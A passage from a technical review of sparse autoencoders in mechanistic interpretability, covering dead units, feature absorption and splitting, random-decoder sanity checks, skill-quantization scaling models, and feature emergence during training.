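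Since nobody knows the true features of Qwen, Chen and colleagues checked whether SAEs trained from different random starts learned the same directions. GBA was more consistent than TopK, but the L1 penalty was more consistent than GBA in three of four comparisons. These comparisons covered only the units with the strongest or most distinctive responses, either the top 0.3% (about 200 units) or the top 0.05% (about 33). The most distinctive GBA units generally fired on about 1% of tokens, so the test provides little evidence about much rarer features.

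### Dead units and lost features

*On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) studies where training can get stuck in SAEs and related methods, such as transcoders, which predict one layer's activations from those of the layer before. If features are so rare that two almost never occur together, the reconstruction loss is nearly a sum with one term per feature. Each term is the error on that feature alone, multiplied by its frequency and average squared strength.

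Having one unit per feature makes this loss very small if the feature directions overlap little. But a small loss doesn't guarantee that each unit responds to only one feature. Suppose unit 1 fires for both of two features and has the decoder vector M₂, while unit 2 fires only for feature 1 and has the decoder vector M₁ − M₂. The SAE then reconstructs each feature perfectly, although unit 1 responds to both.

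Training can also end at a spurious minimum, where the loss is higher than necessary but no small change reduces it. Tang and colleagues consider two features and two units, where only the more active unit fires on each input. If unit 1 responds more strongly to both features, unit 2 is "dead": it never fires, so it receives no gradient. Unit 1 then has to reconstruct both features with one decoder vector. For a given encoder, the best choice is a weighted average of the two feature directions.

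Tang and colleagues call this a local minimum, but the encoder also keeps training. Suppose feature 1 is 99 times as common as feature 2, both have strength 1, and the cosine between their directions is 0.3. Alone, unit 1 does best by pointing its decoder vector almost exactly along feature 1 and responding to feature 2 with a strength of 0.3. This leaves 91% of feature 2's squared length unexplained. Unit 2 stays dead as long as its response to feature 2 is below 0.3. The SAE fails to learn the rare feature despite having a spare unit for it, and unit 1 looks like a good detector of the common feature.

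More generally, Tang and colleagues state without proof that a local minimum exists for every pattern of sharing that some encoder can produce. They use these minima to explain why resampling, which gives dead units new weights during training, helps. New weights can make a dead unit the more active one for some feature. Gradient descent can't do this because a dead unit receives no gradient.

### How a rare feature absorbs part of a common one

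"Feature absorption" usually means that the unit for a general feature stops firing when a more specific feature is present. Shi and colleagues describe a calculation by Chanin and colleagues that shows how the sparsity penalty causes this. Tang and colleagues use the term differently, for any unit that fires for two or more features.

Suppose a language model has one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". Their directions, M₁ and M₂, are perpendicular and have length one. The second feature never occurs without the first. An SAE could represent these features in two ways.

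| | Separate features | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder vectors | M₁ and M₂ | M₁ − M₂ and M₂ |
| Decoder vectors | M₁ and M₂ | M₁ and M₁ + M₂ |
| Activities on other S words | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Activities on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Penalty on "short" | 2λ | 1.41λ |

Both versions reconstruct every input perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty. The unit for "short" now also encodes that the word begins with S, and the general unit no longer fires on that word.

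There is no barrier between the two versions. If the first encoder vector is M₁ − δM₂ and the second decoder vector is M₂ + δM₁, the reconstruction remains perfect and the penalty on "short" is

λ(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)),

which falls steadily as δ goes from 0 to 1. The average saving is proportional to the frequency of "short", so a rarer word creates less pressure towards absorption.

Chanin and colleagues found this case in an SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. One unit detected words beginning with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81, but a different unit fired on "short" in its place. Switching off this second unit lowered the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to the average incorrect letter, by more than 6, while no other unit changed it by as much as 0.5. The effect disappeared when they removed the first-letter direction from the second unit.

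The inputs that activate the general unit most strongly would not reveal the problem, because the errors occur on inputs that don't activate it. Wider SAEs can make the problem worse. In a comparison of more than 200 SAEs that Shi and colleagues cite, increasing the number of units from about 4,000 to 65,000 improved reconstruction and interpretability scores but increased absorption in every design except the Matryoshka SAE, whose loss adds up the reconstruction errors at several levels of sparsity.

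### Why wider SAEs keep splitting features

Absorption is closely related to feature splitting, in which a wider SAE replaces one general unit with several specific ones. For example, a small SAE may have a single unit for base64, a way of writing data as text, while a larger one has separate units for digits and letters in base64. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives both effects from the loss for an ideal SAE, whose activities can be set freely instead of being computed by an encoder.

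We subtract each unit's average activity and rescale the result so that a silent unit has the value −1. If θ is the angle between the decoder vectors of units 1 and 2, then at an optimum −cos θ must lie between the lowest and highest rescaled values that unit 2 takes while unit 1 is silent.

Suppose unit 1 detects dogs and unit 2 detects labradors. When unit 1 doesn't fire there is no dog, so unit 2 is always at −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, so the two units must have the same direction. An optimal SAE therefore can't have a unit for dogs and another for labradors that fires only when the dog unit does. It can have a unit for each breed, which is splitting, or one unit for labradors and another for all other dogs, which is absorption. So the network may have a general feature even if the SAE has no unit for it.

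Splitting would continue as long as the SAE could gain new units. If two units with perpendicular decoder vectors each fire with strength 1, the penalty is 2λ, but with a single unit for the combination it would be only 1.41λ. With unlimited width, an optimal SAE can have one unit for every direction in which data points lie from the offset c, apart from points very close to c. If there were 1,000 features of fixed strength and each data point contained one or two of them, this would take 500,500 units.

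These extra units compete with rare features. With λ = 0.1 and perpendicular features of strength 1, a unit for a missing feature lowers the loss by 0.405 each time the feature occurs. A unit for a pair of features that already have their own units lowers it by 0.054 each time the pair occurs. If two independent features each occur in 5% of inputs, they occur together in 0.25%. A unit for this pair then lowers the average loss more than a unit for any missing feature that occurs in less than about 0.03% of inputs. A wider SAE may therefore add units for ever more specific combinations of common features while still leaving out rare features.

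This can happen even when the data contain no finer features. Shi and colleagues cite an example by Makelov and colleagues in which the data come from two Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of penalties, a randomly constructed SAE with 1,000 units had a lower loss than the best SAE with two units.

Very common features can split too. In a one-dimensional version of the problem, Dorrell finds that a variable gets one unit if it is active less than half the time, and two units with opposite directions otherwise. This matches pairs of frequently active, opposite units that other researchers found in SAEs for Gemma 2.

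Dorrell tested the condition for pairs on an SAE for GPT-2 Small. On the kind of web text used in training, none of the about 14 million pairs formed by 3,700 units violated the condition. Some pairs did violate it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, one unit detected French loan words in the training text but fired widely on French Wikipedia, including every time a certain unit that responds to grammar fired. Two units can therefore be distinct on one kind of text and hierarchical on another. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so passing the test doesn't show that the units match the network's features.

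### Good reconstruction with few true features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAEs recover known features from artificial activations. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features present in each input. The SAEs had 3,200 units, with the correct number active. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some decoder vector was above 0.8.

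When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which limits the number of active units per batch instead of per input, recovered only three features but explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the stricter limit in TopK leaves less room for alternative solutions.

They then let the frequencies range from about 0.0003% to 6%. TopK recovered 43% of the features and three other designs recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. All four explained about 71% of the variance. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, so an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the features.

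The theorem of Chen and colleagues excludes such data, so these failures don't contradict it. The theorem allows frequencies to differ only by logarithmic factors, but here they differ by a factor of 20,000. The most common feature is present in 6% of the inputs that contain any given rare feature, while the theorem requires much less than 1/√3,200, or 1.8%. Even if the frequencies were equal, having 20 features per input would make each one so weak that the theorem would require about 10⁴⁰ units per feature at a firing rate of 1%.

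The theorem also doesn't cover absorption, because the features involved occur together far too often to meet its assumptions. For example, every occurrence of "short" is also an occurrence of a word beginning with S. The theorem doesn't cover the L1 penalty, TopK or GBA with several groups either, so the evidence that those methods recover features is experimental. Tang and colleagues describe minima but don't prove that training reaches any of them. Whether real activations consist of such features is a separate question.

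### SAEs with random directions

Korznikov and colleagues also compared ordinary SAEs with three versions whose training was restricted. One had fixed random decoder vectors, another had fixed random encoder vectors, and in the third, each decoder vector had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 units, trained on activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

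| Measure | Fully trained | Decoder near its start | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Detecting a concept with one unit | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Detecting a concept with five units | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

Guessing would score 0.50 on concept detection. Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe what makes each unit fire and then used the descriptions to predict its activity. The predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the one whose decoder stayed near its start. (Their summary reports 0.69 for concept detection with one unit. That score comes from a random decoder whose directions follow the covariance of the activations.)

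They suspect that SAEs train lazily, in the sense of Chizat and colleagues. In one run, an SAE explained 80% of the variance after 5% of training, compared with 86% at the end, while most decoder vectors were still close to their random initial values. They also point out that among tens of thousands of units, some will match a concept by chance.

The results are a serious problem for these measures, since an SAE can score well without learning good decoder directions. But the limited versions can still learn a lot. In 2,304 dimensions, a random vector has a cosine of only about 0.02 with a given feature direction. If a decoder vector turns towards the feature until its cosine with its starting direction falls to the limit of 0.8, its cosine with the feature rises to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a decoder vector under this limit has practically no chance of matching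 a given feature exactly, but it can always align partially. Even when they raised the limit to 0.95, which reduced concept detection to 0.64, a decoder vector could still reach a cosine of about 0.3 with a feature.

Shi and colleagues note that SAEs with a random decoder or encoder still train their other weights. The encoder determines when a unit fires, so an SAE with a random decoder can have units that detect meaningful concepts. Its lower score for changing facts fits this explanation, because that score depends on the decoder. With a random encoder, only about 30% of the units had descriptions that predicted their activity with more than 70% accuracy.

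Other tests distinguish trained SAEs from random ones more clearly. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which GPT-2 Small has to work out which of two people receives something. SAEs with fixed random decoders were much worse than trained ones at controlling the model's answer through a few units.

Karvonen and colleagues tested SAEs on transformers that process chess moves, where the true state of the board is known. SAEs scored up to 0.85 at reconstructing the board from a trained transformer's activations, and 0.01 when the transformer had random weights. Linear classifiers trained on labelled board positions scored 0.98, so the SAEs captured much, but not all, of what the transformer had learned about the board.

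## How far the theory fits networks trained on real data

The theorems about sparse coding explain how a neuron can come to match one feature direction. Concluding from them that a neuron or direction in a language model stands for one meaningful feature takes three more premises:

1. Real inputs, or a network's activations, are sums of a few feature directions out of a large set.
2. Deep networks in practical use learn these directions in the same way as the small networks in the proofs.
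3. A person would recognise the features as meaningful.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. If only the third fails, for example, a neuron might detect one direction perfectly, but that direction might represent a mix of punctuation and formatting that nobody has a word for.

### Sparse structure in images and text

Images, sound and text all have some of the structure that the sparse coding model assumes. Simon and colleagues report that many kinds of images and audio have similar patterns of sparsity, and that the same general-purpose wavelets (short, localised waves) can describe them. In text, word frequencies follow Zipf's law. In the law's simplest form, the thousandth most common word appears a thousandth as often as the most common one. Images and text are also hierarchical, with small parts combining into larger ones.

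Sparsity is the only one of these properties that supports the theorems. Allen-Zhu and Li assume that features are about equally common and occur independently, and Chen and colleagues' proof for SAEs also requires nearly equal frequencies. But under Zipf's law, frequencies differ by factors of thousands. In a hierarchy, features depend on each other, because a larger whole rarely appears without its parts.

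The equation x = Mz + ξ is more plausible for small patches of an image than for whole objects. An edge at a fixed position adds roughly the same vector to the pixels whenever it appears, but a dog affects different pixels depending on where it is in the picture.

It may fit better inside a trained network. The linear representation hypothesis, as Shi and colleagues state it, is that a layer's activation vector is approximately

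ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + …,

where each ρⱼ measures a property of the input, such as whether it mentions a dog, and wⱼ is a fixed direction.

The best-known evidence from a large commercial model is in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, where Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million units on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 units were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

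The activations therefore have a sparse description, but this result is limited because the training loss rewarded sparsity and up to 35% of the variance remained unexplained. Korznikov and colleagues also found that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the true features. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the units never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

Templeton and colleagues also found that the rarer a concept is, the larger an SAE generally must be to have a unit for it. We would expect this if the model's concepts vary widely in frequency. But an SAE's own loss favours common features, so this finding doesn't show the order in which Claude learned the concepts.

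### The strong feature hypothesis

There is considerable evidence that networks represent many properties of their inputs as directions. The strong feature hypothesis is the much broader claim that every variable in a network's computation is a direction, and that each direction has a meaning a person can understand in isolation. If so, a long enough list of features would describe the network completely, and one could check the network's safety by going through the list.

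One objection is that there may be no natural list of simple concepts. "Dog" could be one concept or a family of breeds. According to Dorrell's analysis, an ideal SAE keeps adding units for combinations of features as it gets wider. A longer list can therefore be more detailed without improving our understanding of how the network works.

Some variables may also have meaning only within a computation. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a network had a similar variable, someone who looked only at the inputs that activate it might find no pattern.

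A system can also act on something that it doesn't represent explicitly. When a chess program chooses a move by searching many moves ahead, some variable must record the choice, but the reasons for it are spread over the whole search rather than stored in a single variable. An animal's habits can promote its reproduction even if nothing in its brain represents that goal. So even if a researcher finds no direction for a goal in a network, the network may still pursue it.

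Many uses of interpretability need only the weaker claim. To show that a model represents security flaws in code, a researcher needs to find only one direction. Templeton and colleagues found units that responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although they had trained the SAEs only on text. Changing the units' activity changed the model's output in ways that matched the units' labels, which would be surprising if the directions were arbitrary. The researchers acknowledge that their set of features is incomplete and warn against reading too much into a feature for lying, since representing the concept of lying differs from lying.

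The counter is less of a problem if researchers study what a unit affects as well as what activates it. A direction for a counter would also be compatible with linear representation and superposition, and Elhage and colleagues deliberately defined features to include properties nobody understands. But accepting this answer means giving up the claim that every direction has a meaning a person can recognise.

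The chess objection is harder to answer because it concerns things that a search for directions would never find. We can't use the theorems about two-layer networks to determine how often such things occur. In those networks, the hidden layer receives the input directly and the output is a weighted sum of the hidden units, so there are no intermediate steps in which a long computation could take place.

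### Frequent skills first

One consequence of the second premise can be tested without knowing a network's features. A feature contributes to the gradient only when it is present, so a network should learn rare features later than equally difficult common ones. If it learns them the way networks learn parities, each should also appear suddenly after a plateau.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, used these ideas to explain scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss falls smoothly as a power of its size, its data or its training time. They suppose that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, or "quanta", and that a network either has a skill or lacks it. The kth most common skill is useful in a fraction of examples proportional to

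k^−(α+1),

and networks learn the skills in order of frequency.

If every missing skill costs the same amount of loss whenever it is needed, a network with the first n skills has an excess loss proportional to the total frequency of all the others, which is about n^−α. Two further assumptions turn this into scaling laws:

- If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, the excess loss of a network with N parameters is proportional to N^−α.
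- If the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, S training steps are enough for about S^(1/(α+1)) skills, and the excess loss is proportional to S^−(α/(α+1)).

The smooth curve is then an average over many sudden steps.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on a mixture of 500 sparse parity problems, with extra input bits indicating which problem to solve. They used α = 0.4, so the most common problem made up about a third of the examples and the rarest about one in 17,000. Two-layer ReLU networks learned the problems one by one, roughly in order of frequency. They learned each problem quite suddenly, while the average loss followed a power law. Each parity involved three bits, so differences in difficulty had little effect.

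The evidence from language models was less clear. Michaud and colleagues compared models from the open Pythia family, with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters (not counting embeddings). The loss fell as a power of the parameter count, with an exponent of about 0.083, although the largest model didn't fit the trend. In the quantization model, this exponent implies that a skill ten times further down the list is about 12 times rarer.

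On some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it dropped at several. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting most tokens depends on several skills. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a sum of enough small steps can approximate any smooth decline.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. The paper's alternative, the Domino model, predicts that the two exponents are equal, which agrees better with published results. If skill frequencies are exactly proportional to 1/k, as in the simplest form of Zipf's law, both models predict an exponent of zero for parameters, which contradicts observation.

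The order in which a network learns skills also depends on their difficulty, not just their frequency. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) proposes that the time to learn a skill is proportional to κ/p, where p is the fraction of examples that need it and κ measures how hard it is to learn given the skills the network already has. Suppose skill A has p = 0.01 and κ = 1, and skill B has p = 0.05 and κ = 10. A takes 100 units of time and B takes 200, so the network learns the rarer skill first. If knowing A then reduces B's κ to 2, as in the staircase effect, B takes only 40 more units.

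Minniti and colleagues first trained networks on 64 two-bit parities that differed in frequency but not difficulty. The networks learned more frequent parities earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. In a second experiment, each task combined its own parity with the result of another task, its "parent". When tasks appeared about as often as their parents, the network learned the parents first. When tasks appeared five times as often as their parents, it learned most of them before their parents, probably by a more direct route. A network can therefore develop different internal structures for the same functions if their frequencies differ.

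Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, looked for such steps in more than 110 training runs, with models from 290 million to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of real text and code. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each token in a fixed validation set. The loss on a typical token stayed flat, dropped over a fairly short interval and then levelled off. The models tended to learn frequent tokens earlier. The spread of learning times across tokens accounted for most of the shape of the smooth overall loss curve.

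The same token's loss dropped at similar times in runs with different random seeds, so the order in which tokens are learned depends mainly on the data. This is compatible with the lottery among neurons, because a feature could appear at the same time in each run but in different neurons. Wang and colleagues also tested the learning times by giving more weight to texts with many tokens that a model was due to learn between steps 2,000 and 3,800. The validation loss then fell 11% faster.

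Their method can't show that each token depends on a single skill. It fits an S-shaped curve, which has only one centre, so it gives one learning time even for a loss that falls in three small steps. They describe the curve as a way to find the main drop, which is consistent with Michaud and colleagues' finding that most tokens improve at several scales.

### Following features through training

A drop in the loss on a token doesn't show which features caused it. More direct studies look for features in checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. Features are hard to track from one checkpoint to the next because separately trained SAEs number their units differently. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) also found that an SAE trained on the final checkpoint of Pythia-160M reconstructed the activations of early checkpoints poorly.

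*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) studies 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, from step 0 to step 143,000, using a crosscoder, a kind of SAE that reads several checkpoints at once. Each unit has one activity but a separate decoder vector for each checkpoint, and the vector's length shows how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint.

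Some features existed in the random starting network and later faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later times, some abruptly and some gradually. Around step 1,000, most features also turned nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions, then turned more slowly. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a similar turn away from the starting weights for feature learning, although their result concerns a neuron's weights rather than directions in a layer's activations.

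The features' common starting point doesn't fit a theory in which frequency alone determines when they form. If learning time were inversely proportional to frequency, a feature 100 times rarer would take 100 times as long to form. Either the timing also depends on how difficult a feature is to learn or on which features it builds on, or the crosscoder missed the rarest features.

Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features, but they did not measure frequency in this comparison. More complex features tended to peak later, with a correlation of 0.309, so complexity explains only about 10% of the variation in timing. In the larger model, features that detect the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a sequence from earlier in the text, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This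 is the order we would expect from a staircase, since earlier work had found that the attention heads behind induction depend on heads that track the previous token.

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) compares embedded questions ("I know what she ate") with pseudo-clefts ("What she ate was soup"), which are about 15 times rarer in a standard collection of English sentences. To measure the strength of the mechanism behind each construction, the study copied activations from one sentence into another and recorded the effect on the model's predictions. In the model's main activation vectors, the effect for embedded questions was close to its final level by training step 4,000, while the effect for pseudo-clefts was still below its final level at step 10,000. Both rose gradually. The more common construction was learned first, as the theory predicts,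 but with only two constructions, the difference could also come from difficulty.

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate SAEs at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M and matched units that fired on the same tokens. New features appeared about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the features that fired most broadly at step 1,000 lasted until the end of training, compared with 0.6% of those that fired most narrowly.

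This seems to favour common features, but the method could hardly have found rare ones. Stecher and colleagues counted a unit only if it was active on at least 0.5% of their sample. In the worked example of sparse coding, each feature appears in about 0.28% of inputs, so a perfect detector for one would not have been counted. Some of the apparent births and deaths could also come from the SAEs instead of the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that two large SAEs for the same layer of Llama 3 8B, differing only in random seed, shared only 30% of their features.

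The Pythia models in these checkpoint studies have fewer than 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models in use. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) report in *The Birth of Knowledge* that features for some categories emerge only above certain model sizes, so the timing seen in small models may not hold in larger ones.

### What the proofs leave out

Even if a network learns features in the predicted order, it may do so by a different mechanism from the one in the proofs. The table lists the main differences between a typical feature-learning theorem and a language model.

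| In most of the proofs | In a language model | Why it could matter |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | Many layers that train together | A layer's feature directions can change while it learns them |
| No attention | Attention combines information from different positions | Whether a feature is present can depend on distant words |
| Independent features of similar frequency | Correlated and nested features of very different frequency | Common features can hide rare ones or merge with them |
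| One label with two values, or a single number | A choice among thousands of possible next tokens | Different features can predict different tokens |
| Hand-set thresholds or fixed output weights | Training sets all the weights | Thresholds may not select features in the same way |
| Gradient descent | Usually Adam or a similar optimiser | Rare features may be at less of a disadvantage |

Some of these differences could help features separate. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, a dense mixture forms because every feature helps predict the same label. If features predict different tokens, they don't all push a neuron in the same direction, so the mixture could be weaker or take another form. Nobody has proved this for a language model. The purification experiments on CIFAR-10 use deep networks, but they can't test the mechanism feature by feature.

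Simon and colleagues describe the gap more generally. Theorists have two main kinds of solvable model. Deep linear networks capture how several layers of weights change together, but they can compute only linear functions of the input. Kernel methods can learn nonlinear functions, but their features stay fixed. Apart from a few special cases, no solvable model combines depth with nonlinear learning. Theorists also lack a theory of natural data, including an account of which statistics of a dataset determine what a network learns from it.

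Very different networks often end up with similar representations, which is one reason for optimism about the theory. Simon and colleagues cite evidence of this across random starts, widths and architectures, and even between vision and language models. The similarity tends to increase as models improve. If the outcome depends mainly on the data, some of the details missing from the proofs may not matter. But how similar the representations appear depends strongly on the measure used. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky's comparison of activation functions also shows that two layers can have nearly the same overall representation while distributing it quite differently across their neurons.

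### From a direction to a meaning

The third premise concerns meaning, and studies that report "finding a feature" often provide quite different kinds of evidence for it. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim:

1. **Representation:** some decoder predicts the feature from the activations better than a baseline that doesn't use them.
2. **Accessibility:** a decoder of a stated kind, such as a linear one, reads the feature accurately.
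3. **Identification:** a method recovers the feature's actual direction, apart from its sign and scale.
4. **Functional substitution:** the model behaves the same if a reconstruction replaces its activations.
5. **Causal deployment:** changing the feature changes the model's behaviour through the pathway the claim describes.
6. **Mechanistic faithfulness:** an explanation in terms of features predicts the results of new interventions that played no part in developing it.

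Evidence for one level may not support another. In the earlier example of words that begin with S, an SAE with separate features and one with absorption both reconstruct every activation perfectly, so both pass the fourth level. They can't both pass the third, because their directions differ.

The theorems about feature learning are mostly results at the third level. The theorist chooses M and can therefore prove that a neuron's weights line up with one of M's columns. This level is the hardest to test in a trained language model because, as Shi and colleagues point out, one must first hypothesize what the features are and then estimate their directions. Most evidence from experiments on real models is at other levels. Classifiers trained on activations test the first two, and steering and ablation (removing a feature's contribution) provide evidence for the fifth.

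A direction could pass all six levels without matching any human concept, so saying that a feature has a good label is a separate claim. Stecher and colleagues found a case where labels did not match causal importance.

Researchers identified 51 features in Pythia-160M that persisted through most of training. A language model labelled each feature using the eight tokens that activated it most. The model was fairly confident in its labels for 32 features, including some for discourse markers and word endings. The other 19 responded mostly to fragments, such as the symbol that replaces an unreadable character.

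| Features removed | Rise in loss | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 51 | 0.90 | 0.51 to 1.26 |
| 32 with clear labels | 0.001 | −0.31 to 0.17 |
| 19 with unclear labels | 0.91 | 0.06 to 2.55 |

A rise of 0.9 means the probability the model gives to the correct next token typically falls to about 40% of its previous value. Nearly all of this effect came from the features with unclear labels. The last interval is very wide, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and the result comes from one small model. Still, keeping only the features with clear labels would have missed the ones with the largest measured effect.

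Whether a label counts as clear also depends on the judge. A second language model labelled 20 of the features without access to the first one's answers. Its concept matched the first model's in 18 cases, but its confidence level matched in only 10. One feature's eight strongest tokens were all the replacement character. The first model labelled this feature as noise, with low confidence, while the second confidently labelled it as a detector of encoding errors, which would make it interpretable.

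Templeton and colleagues tested their labels by checking whether the concept was present when a unit was active, and whether changing the unit's activity had the expected effect on the output. Both tests supported the labels well for features such as the Golden Gate Bridge. But they had picked these examples because their meanings were straightforward, and they say they have no rigorous way to tell whether their features capture the model's computation faithfully. On the scale above, they have evidence for the fifth level in selected cases but not for the sixth.

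Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of training can support this work without replacing it. They list four assumptions that interpretability researchers often make:

- Features correspond to directions (linear representability).
- Particular parts of the network contain them (locality).
- Each feature matters for only a few inputs (sparsity).
- Complex computations consist of simpler ones (compositionality).

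A mathematical theory could define these assumptions precisely and derive when each one holds. The proofs about lucky neurons do this for locality in one data model.

Meaning is hard to express mathematically. Simon and colleagues note that nobody can write a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats by their pixel values, which is why people train networks to do it. They therefore conclude that a theory of training is too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own, and that theorists need the experiments of interpretability researchers, just as those researchers need the theorists' mathematics.
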